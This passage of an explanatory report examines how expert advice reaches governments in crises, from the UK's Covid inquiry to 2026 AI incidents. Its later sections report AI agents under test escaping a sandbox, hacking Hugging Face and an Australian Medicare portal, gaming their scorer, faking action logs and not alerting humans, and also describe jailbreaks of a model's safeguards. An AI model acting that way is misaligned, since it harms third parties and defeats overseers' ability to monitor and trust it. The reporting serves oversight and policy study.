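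The government published the participants' names on 4 May 2020 and, on 29 May, the minutes of all the meetings. Vallance, who had pushed for publication, later agreed that the government should have done this from the start. Whitty also favoured publishing the advice by default, but he was more cautious about names because members of the public had abused and threatened some scientists. The best experts may refuse to help if they fear for their families.

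Publishing only SAGE's advice could make it look as if the scientists alone had shaped policy. Economic considerations strongly influenced the decision to ease restrictions that summer, but the Treasury's advice remained private. Hallett recommended that governments routinely publish economic and social advice too, with exceptions for reasons such as national security and personal safety.

### The cost of a week's delay

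About 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July 2020 if the government had imposed the lockdown on 16 March or immediately afterwards, according to modelling cited in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that Hallett described this as a 48 per cent reduction in first-wave deaths.

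A week can make so much difference because infections grow exponentially. If the number of infected people doubles every *d* days, then acting a week earlier means starting with fewer of them by a factor of

2^(7/*d*).

If infections were doubling every seven days, locking down a week earlier would have roughly halved infections and eventually deaths. The Inquiry's figure of 48 per cent is close to this. But the result depends heavily on the growth rate, which was uncertain at the time.

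The Spectator's *Covid report* (2025), a short item in a conservative magazine, noted that critics were already disputing the figure on the ground that modelling does not establish anything. That objection is too sweeping, since any estimate of the effects of a lockdown that did not happen needs some kind of model. There are better reasons for caution. Hallett's own report explains that epidemic models usually treat people's behaviour as constant unless the government intervenes, while real people changed their habits unpredictably. Some were probably already staying at home in mid-March. The estimate also stops on 1 July, so it does not show how many of the people saved might have died in a later wave. The conclusion that earlier action would have saved many lives is fairly safe, but the exact number is much less reliable.

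The Inquiry also suggested that earlier, milder restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary, which is even harder to test. A former government insider quoted by the BBC complained that the Inquiry had failed to obtain statements from "crucial people". The UK government broadly agreed with the Inquiry's recommendations in its formal response, published in March 2026.

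### The Red Dawn e-mails

In the United States, Duane Caneva, chief medical officer at the Department of Homeland Security, hosted an e-mail conversation about COVID-19 among doctors and public health experts. It began in January 2020 with a small circle of medical experts and friends. The members called themselves Red Dawn, after a 1984 film in which Americans resist a foreign invasion. Phawker's *HOT DOCUMENTS* (2020) reproduces the New York Times' introduction to the e-mails.

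Several of them had helped write the national pandemic plan in the mid-2000s, according to ABC News' *As coronavirus threatened invasion, a new 'Red Dawn' team tried to save*. The chain reached 25 federal officials at various times, including senior medical advisers in the health and defence departments.

Carter Mecher, a senior medical adviser at the Department of Veterans Affairs, was one of the most persistent members. On 28 January, six days after SAGE's first meeting, he warned that WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were "behind the curve", as *Any Way You Cut It, This Is Going to Be Bad* (2020) reported. He wanted colleges and universities to close. On 25 February he sent round a chart projecting as many as 1.7 million American deaths, according to American Oversight's *We are flying blind*. The US surgeon general was copied on several messages in that chain.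 E-mails from late February also included a warning to plan for a shortage of protective equipment, according to KFF Health News' *CDC fumbled early communication with public health officials*.

*He Could Have Seen What Was Coming* (Lipton, Sanger and colleagues, 2020) describes Mecher urging senior public health officials to prepare for drastic action. Yet it is difficult to identify a federal decision that the e-mails changed. An official could read a warning, agree with it and assume that someone else would act. Nobody was responsible for turning the messages into a single recommendation, taking it to the White House and bringing back an answer. The Conficker volunteers had similar trouble when they relied on acquaintances in several government departments.

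One advantage of the informality was that Mecher could argue for closing universities in January without wondering whether politicians would accept it, while some of SAGE's modellers held back in March because of that concern. But the group is easy to overrate in hindsight, because the New York Times published the e-mails that April, when the worst fears in them seemed to be coming true, and newspapers rarely publish the many private warnings that turn out to be wrong. Officials who had received these messages in January would have needed some way to check them against other evidence.

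### Advising and deciding

SAGE did better at Fukushima largely because ministers asked it a narrower question, whether radiation threatened people in one city. Specialists could calculate an upper limit on the danger, the answer did not depend on how the British public behaved, and officials could turn that answer into travel advice within hours. Asking people to leave Tokyo for a while was also far less disruptive than closing a country's schools and businesses.

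By contrast, no calculation could settle whether to impose a lockdown. SAGE could estimate how many people would fall ill, but not how much schooling or income the country should give up to protect them. That depends on how people value different harms and who would suffer them. The question also changed every few weeks for two years, but SAGE had been designed for short emergencies.

The comparison probably makes the Fukushima advice look better than it should, because that advice has never had scrutiny like that of the Covid-19 Inquiry, with its 166 witnesses. Much of the favourable evidence comes from Beddington himself, and Wright's report suggests that some ministers were less happy with him. Even the Fukushima advice involved a value judgement, since someone had to decide how small a risk would justify telling people to stay.

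Advisers have defended their work during the pandemic by pointing to the limits of their job. Vallance told the Inquiry that "science advisers advise and ministers decide". A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argues that nobody has proposed a convincing alternative to SAGE, and that many of its critics misunderstand its role. On this view, elected politicians had to balance competing considerations and answer for the result.

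Ministers themselves blurred that division by saying they were "following the science", or something close to it, at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Whitty thought the phrase could mislead people, because ministers were also weighing economic, social and practical matters, as they should. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, suggested that politicians had used it to deflect blame for unpopular decisions. In 1992, Haas had described the temptation to use experts in this way. Hallett agreed that the phrase obscured ministers' responsibility, and thought it might have contributed to the abuse of scientists.

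The advisers' defence is a sound rule about who should be accountable, but it does not fully describe what advisers do. They choose which options to model first and how to describe the uncertainty, and both choices affect what ministers believe they can do. SPI-M-O's late start on modelling lockdown is the clearest example. Ministers could have prevented it by saying in February that they wanted to see every option, however extreme.

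An AI emergency might leave no time for such a conversation. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend giving AI security institutes, which now only advise, a formal mandate to respond to crises. They also want governments to establish in advance who may take which emergency decisions and what conditions would trigger them, all subject to democratic control. If an institute could restrict a model on its own authority, its scientists could no longer say that they only advise, and ministers would need to decide beforehand how much disruption to hospitals or banks the institute is allowed to cause.

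## AI security institutes and the Claude Mythos Preview evaluation in 2026

An AI security institute employs people who test models all year, whereas SAGE has to assemble its experts once an emergency begins. In April 2026 the American frontier developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public because of its skill at hacking. Within eight days, British ministers were citing their own institute's tests of the model. In June the US government cut off foreign access to two newer Anthropic models, but it is much harder to establish which technical experts the government had listened to.

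### From the developer to the minister

An institute needs access to a model before it can test it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements to test major developers' models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Developers also benefit, because testers may find a weakness in time to fix it. Before releasing its Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic asked the US government, the British institute and private organisations to try to defeat the model's safeguards. They and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours on this, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

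The results then have to reach someone in power. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff work for a cabinet minister. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce, which also controls what American companies may export. Both institutes advise but cannot order a developer to withhold a model.

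### The international network

In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said the network had refocused on the science behind AI evaluation.

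Members have tested models together at least three times. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's Llama 3.1 on the same sets of questions, and their experts met weekly to compare results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says each team recorded settings such as how much randomness to allow in the answers and how long an answer could be. These settings can change a model's score, so institutes that don't record them may disagree about a model only because their settings differed, much as the seismologists of 1959 disagreed about magnitudes.

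Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, on whether models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists the participants, which do not include the United States. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a third exercise, on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. That exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

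In July 2026 the network met again in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, which covers how independent testers should define what they are measuring, keep logs and make their results comparable with other people's. Two members published their own papers on ordinary testing that would also be useful in an emergency. The French institute advised testers with limited time to settle first which decision their work will inform and what result would change it, and to begin with quick tests. The Canadian institute recommended being open about methods but withholding details that would help an attacker. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which summarises this work, does not mention crisis response.

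### What the British institute measured

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds of task the institute gave the model. The first was a set of separate puzzles in which a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve hidden text. Mythos solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

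An intruder in a real network has to complete many such steps in sequence. The institute had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all. Mythos was the first model to finish the simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

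Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for three successes in ten runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The average number of steps completed is better evidence of improvement, because it also counts progress in attempts that failed partway. Mythos was still improving at the institute's limit on computing per attempt, so the results may understate what it could do with more computing.

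The simulation was also easier than most real targets. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked common security software, and Mythos was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The testers had told it to attack and given it access to the network. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside, but they could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involved industrial equipment. That failure does not show whether it could attack such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers first.

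The institute updated its findings on 13 May. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos had completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. The rise from three to six completions of the first simulation could easily be chance. Completing the second was stronger evidence of improvement, since no model had done it before.

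### Ministers, banks and other institutes

On 15 April, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told British business leaders in a letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that the institute had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. They also cited the institute's assessment that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk, rehearse their response to an attack, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for the National Cyber Security Centre's free warning service.

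The letter is the clearest case of a British decision that drew on the evaluation. It came eight days after Anthropic's announcement, but the time from first signs to decision was longer, because Anthropic must have seen those signs earlier in its own tests. Ministers told businesses that the threat had grown but did not mention that the test network was undefended. They also wrote of "frontier model capabilities" in general, whereas The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes the institute's estimates as applying to cyber capabilities. The article gives the February estimate as 4.7 months and reports that it was unclear whether Mythos marked a new trend or a single jump. The practical advice is still sound despite these omissions, because updating software and controlling access protect the weakly defended systems that Mythos could attack.

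Financial regulators had begun acting before the letter. The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had called in the heads of banks in Washington the previous week. By 13 April the Bank of England had put Mythos on the agenda of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which includes the chief executives of Britain's eight largest banks. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) listed the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre among the participants, but not the institute.

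Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, seems to have had little warning. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) quotes him on 14 April saying "you wake up to find" that Anthropic might have changed cyber risk altogether. He thought this was on the previous Friday, which would have been three days after the announcement. His remark does not show whether anyone else at the Bank knew earlier.

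CMORG met on 22 April and declared the financial sector "prepared" (Bloomberg, *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says*, 2026). On 15 May the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement telling firms to find and repair weaknesses faster and to manage the risks from their suppliers (summary: RegAlert, *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models*, 2026). The institute took part in a CMORG meeting that month, and in June CMORG published guidance that the National Cyber Security Centre helped write.

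Bailey (2026) described these later steps in a letter to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee on 9 July. He repeated the caveat that success in a simulation does not show that a model could reliably attack a well-defended target. He also warned that if models help defenders find thousands of flaws, banks will have to install fixes much more often, and a faulty fix can itself cause an outage. A hacking test cannot measure this danger. The Bank was considering whether to require stronger recovery arrangements, such as a stand-in facility that could provide a minimum service after an attack.

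The evaluation probably influenced the tone of this work more than the decision to begin it. Regulators reacted first to Anthropic's announcement, but the institute gave them and the ministers a way to check the company's claims independently. No British authority restricted the model. The alarm over Mythos also prompted American and Chinese officials to explore reviving talks on an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times.

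The institute has not said when Anthropic gave it access to Mythos, or whether it briefed ministers before 7 April. It is also not publicly known whether regulators saw the results before everyone else. According to the UK government, Jarvis said at a conference in April that the institute was working directly with a range of companies and that Kendall was meeting major firms, but no public account covers energy, telecoms or hospitals in as much detail as banks. The institute does not report sharing its results early with other members of the network. On 28 April, after publication, Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from its work (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

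### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a more advanced model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only went to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that Anthropic trusted to use it for defence. Three days later the US government barred foreigners from using either. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) give these dates:

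| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Bessent that his researchers have found a way around Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | The administration tells Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. An export-control order arrives shortly after 5 pm, and both models are offline by 10 pm |
| 14 June | Senior Anthropic technical staff are in Washington to meet White House officials |
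| 26 June | The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off the models for everyone. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5.

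#### The advice that officials received

The best-documented technical advice came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had used a series of prompts to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. They told Anthropic. Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. However, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Either way, the finding reached Bessent, a cabinet member, through Jassy, and no account describes the researchers speaking to Bessent themselves.

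The National Security Agency (NSA) had a separate reason to want emergency export controls and was pressing for them even before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had expanded Project Glasswing to about 50 more organisations than the administration had approved. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* also traces the dispute to this expansion. Amazon's report may therefore have given officials an opportunity to take a measure that some of them already wanted.

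A senior tester at the British institute had also reported weaknesses, writing publicly on the day of the release that his team had made progress towards a general way around Fable's safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* argues that if the safeguards were easy to defeat, the risk could be large enough to justify government action. But Herrera and Nolan's description of the order, which draws on a copy that Bloomberg News obtained, mentions no British finding, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. It was therefore unclear whether the institute's warning had any influence, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted at the time.

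Accounts of the final hours conflict. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and a person familiar with the company told Fortune that it had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning of a security threat. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's method, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion with the company.

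It is also unknown whether any government expert reproduced Amazon's result before the order. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, but neither Anthropic nor Fortune describes CAISI giving advice beforehand. The published accounts do not indicate whether the US government warned the British institute or any other ally.

#### Judging the severity of a bypass

Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code. It had made a similar comparison by the evening of the order, so government testers might have been able to make one too. The comparison would not have ruled out a more serious bypass, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result.

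After the order, Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases. It said CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CyberScoop also reported CAISI's role, citing Anthropic. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred instead to his department's evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the danger that the models would reach unauthorised users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

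The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale. If officials adopt it too, a score on the scale could trigger government action, though they may not want the companies they oversee to write it alone.

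### A rapid-response team for the network

Chatham House proposes that the international network host rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries. The teams would diagnose a threat, help stop it from getting worse and, ideally, coordinate governments' responses. The proposal bases the teams on the medical experts whom WHO brings together during outbreaks, as it did for SARS, and on computer emergency teams. Chatham House prefers the network to a new international organisation because the institutes already employ scarce specialists, test AI models together and have agreements with developers. It recommends starting with countries that trust each other and already share intelligence.

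Events in 2026 support part of this argument. The British institute quickly produced a useful assessment of Mythos, and a team from several institutes could have checked it or run more attempts. During the dispute over Fable, an outside team might have told both governments within a day whether Amazon's finding was unusual.

But such a team would depend on developers voluntarily granting access. Investigating a failure in progress is also harder than testing a model before release, because it may require the company's logs and help from its engineers. After the suspension, Anthropic promised the US government, not the network, earlier access and rapid warnings of serious bypasses. Chatham House suggests giving governments emergency powers to request data quickly, but these would help only governments with authority over the company.

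An institute that depends on developers could also be reluctant to criticise them, in case they stop cooperating. The evidence from June is mildly reassuring, since the British tester publicly reported weaknesses in Fable on the day Anthropic released it. But he might not have been able to report a failure that the company wanted to keep secret.

The network's mandate is another obstacle. Its members have focused on measurement for the past year, and their next planned guidance is about testing agents. That work would help a response team, which needs methods that everyone accepts, but it does not give the team authority to send staff abroad or advise another country's ministers. Chatham House acknowledges that governments would have to expand the network's mandate, resolve rivalries with other national agencies and secure the institutes' funding and political legitimacy.

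A team of allies would also leave out countries that might be affected. China does not belong to the network. Chatham House mentions the EU, the G7, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as possible foundations for such a team, but Kenya and South Korea, which are members of the network, belong to none of these. They could be asked to help test models in normal times and then be excluded in an emergency. Bailey's *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (2026) called for stronger international coordination on testing models before wide release, arguing that no country can seal itself off from the risks.

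The differences between the American and British bodies may be the hardest problem. Britain has made its institute the government's main source of technical advice on frontier AI. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June made the NSA director responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". It also called for a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The Center for AI Safety notes that the order divided testing among several security agencies and did not give CAISI the central role. A British tester with an urgent question might therefore reach a CAISI colleague who lacks the relevant information, while the people who have it work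 at an intelligence agency outside the network.

American export rules could prevent an allied team from working. The June order applied to any foreign national, so British, Japanese or Canadian experts would have needed a licence before they could examine the model. Governments could avoid this by licensing named members of each institute in advance for emergencies. They would also need to decide which American agency the team should call.

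## The AI agent incidents of summer 2026: who told governments, and when

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into other organisations' computers. The two best-documented targets were Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement within five days. The Australian government heard nothing for 83 days, until an e-mail arrived in a public mailbox, and nobody dealt with the e-mail until the next afternoon. Neither incident put lives at risk or required a minister to make a decision the same day, but both left detailed records of how news of an AI failure passed from engineers to officials.

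### Two companies, one attack

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. They escaped, and from 11 to 13 July they moved through Hugging Face's systems until its security team stopped them. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company did not know whose agent it was.

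Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It used a Chinese model instead, as Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reported. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work, though such access would have been more useful before the attack.

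OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its research systems on 19 July. Its staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. The next day they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the address of an OpenAI server.

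Each company had part of the evidence, and they made the connection the day they compared records. If Hugging Face had sent that server address to the main AI developers on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised it immediately, though it is unclear when Hugging Face found it. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July.

### American agencies and Congress

Hugging Face, the victim, made the first known report to a US agency. It called the FBI before OpenAI alerted the company, according to people who spoke to Reuters (*OpenAI agent hack*, The Straits Times), and its 16 July announcement mentioned a report to law enforcement. The FBI therefore probably learned of the break-in within five days, but nobody had identified the attacker by then. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation.

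OpenAI's contacts with the government are harder to date. In the week of its announcement, a spokesperson told reporters that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. An unnamed source said the company had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. Neither named an agency, an official or a date, so it is unclear whether OpenAI told CAISI, the American institute that tests frontier models.

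No US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents (Fortune, 2026). Members of Congress Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to the company to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said it refused to answer their questions.

By September some federal agencies were victims themselves. On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside organisations about its models' behaviour. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal named the Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission among those affected.

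### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to identify its own agents, but its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June another alert led responders to the same improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

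On 5 July, after the store crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, made repairs and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

The time to decision looks much longer when measured from the first of these signs. The first documented decision, which was to carry on, came 32 days later, and the decision to stop the hacking test altogether came on 20 July, 55 days after that first sign. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance in early July. It also says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. British health officials had a similar problem with WannaCry.

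An alert that reached responders and identified the right test should have been enough reason to inform someone senior, even though the early signs were less clear at the time than they look in hindsight. OpenAI often runs several tests at once, and people familiar with its practices told Reuters that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

OpenAI's monitoring system now pages staff at any hour about the most serious alerts, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The company estimates that this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but the estimate relies on its own reconstruction of events.

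### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, and METR accepted no payment, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). Their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

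The researchers found that more than 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Only a few considered alerting a person, and none of them did so.

The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that all the evidence pointed to models trying to obtain the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had successfully faked some records of their own actions. METR called the faking it found small-scale, but it suggests that a developer's logs may not be enough to establish what happened in an emergency.

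According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so they did not investigate the warnings in May and June or establish when OpenAI first knew about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind most of the attack. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it meant the researchers could not query it for evidence.

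OpenAI also had some control over what the researchers published. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) says that the company could redact non-public information, influenced the emphasis of the final text, and allowed only thirty extracts from the models' reasoning to be quoted word for word. The researchers paraphrased the rest. Because there was too much material for people to read, the researchers used AI models to analyse it. They doubted those models' reliability and warned that the results might overstate how well the agents had coordinated.

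Both reports rely on records that OpenAI holds, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than the SARS laboratories got from testing their own patients. However, the outsiders corrected the company on an important point, which suggests that OpenAI's restrictions did not prevent them from reaching independent conclusions.

The analysis appeared 37 days after OpenAI had identified its agents, too late to help with the first decisions, but it helped prompt a Senate investigation. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, cited it when he opened the investigation into OpenAI on 9 September. He sent the company 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

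Hawley accused OpenAI of continuing its tests even though it knew the agents were behaving dangerously. METR and Redwood had not examined that question, but OpenAI's own report partly supports him, since responders knew about the message board on 27 June and let the test continue.

### An e-mail to a public mailbox

The agent that entered the Medicare portal had been assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another Australian health body. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States), it hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records.

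Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November at a senator's request. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the break-in at the time. OpenAI discovered it only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to search the records of billions of agent runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August.

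OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, through an address where the public can report security flaws. It said that one of its models had found a way to run instructions on the server, described what the model had read and created there, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence.

OpenAI probably had better ways to reach the government. It had a team in Australia, which the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, contacted the day after learning of the breach. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the government was formally told, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

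### Nine days in Canberra

Staff at Services Australia found the e-mail on Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and started checking the flaw after the weekend. On Tuesday they confirmed it, told the Signals Directorate at 5.26 pm and took the portal offline at 6 pm. They rated the impact as low.

News then travelled more slowly. At a regular catch-up on Thursday, the agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, briefed advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible. Gallagher held an urgent meeting with the agency the next day. Her office told the prime minister's office on Saturday 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's e-mail.

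Australia's AI Safety Institute also heard about it that Saturday. That afternoon someone in Gallagher's office had texted McDonald to ask whether the agency had involved the institute. He replied that it had not, because it had been concentrating on checking and fixing the flaw. The staffer suggested giving the institute some information by Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

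Some of this caution was reasonable. No agency can ring the prime minister's office about every tip it receives, and Services Australia had closed the portal before it briefed anyone in the minister's office. But Services Australia's "low" rating reflected only the damage to data, not the wider significance of an AI agent breaking into a government system on its own. A specialist at the institute would probably have recognised that significance sooner, though the institute could not have repaired the portal.

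The finding also became more reassuring as it was passed up the hierarchy. OpenAI had written that it found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. The briefing document prepared for Gallagher on 18 September widened this to no evidence that "credentials or data were accessed, altered or deleted". Read literally, that contradicted OpenAI's e-mail, which said the model had read internal program files.

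Gallagher's staff learned from news reports that OpenAI planned to disclose other incidents within days, and worried that it might reveal the Medicare breach too. McDonald said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to announce anything without the government's consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September.

### Delay in detection and delay in notification

The table counts the days from each break-in. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

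| Event | Hugging Face | Day | Medicare portal | Day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 0 | 19 June | 0 |
| Police or a security agency hears of it | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 5 or earlier | 15 September, from Services Australia | 88 |
| OpenAI identifies its agents | 20 July | 9 | By 12 August | 54 or earlier |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 9 | 10 September | 83 |
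| A minister's office hears of it | Not applicable | | 17 September | 90 |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | Not applicable | | 19 September | 92 |
| The public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 10 | Late September | About 14 weeks |

The e-mail came 83 days after the Medicare break-in, measured in either country's time. The count is 84 if the break-in is given its American date and the e-mail its Australian date.

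OpenAI took nine days to detect its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack and up to 54 days in the Medicare case. It told Hugging Face on the day of detection but waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. The Australian government then took seven days to inform a minister's office and nine to inform the prime minister's office.

These delays have different remedies. A law requiring immediate notification could have shortened the delay in the Medicare case by about a month, but the portal would still have been open to attack for the 54 days before OpenAI knew anything. Shortening that period would have required better monitoring, either of OpenAI's tests or of the portal.

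Hugging Face found the intruders itself, because it had a capable security team and the attack was large. The Medicare intrusion, by contrast, was small and brief. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's e-mail. The Hugging Face investigation led indirectly to the discovery in Australia, since OpenAI might have had no reason to search its old records if Hugging Face had missed its intruders.

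### Reasons for waiting

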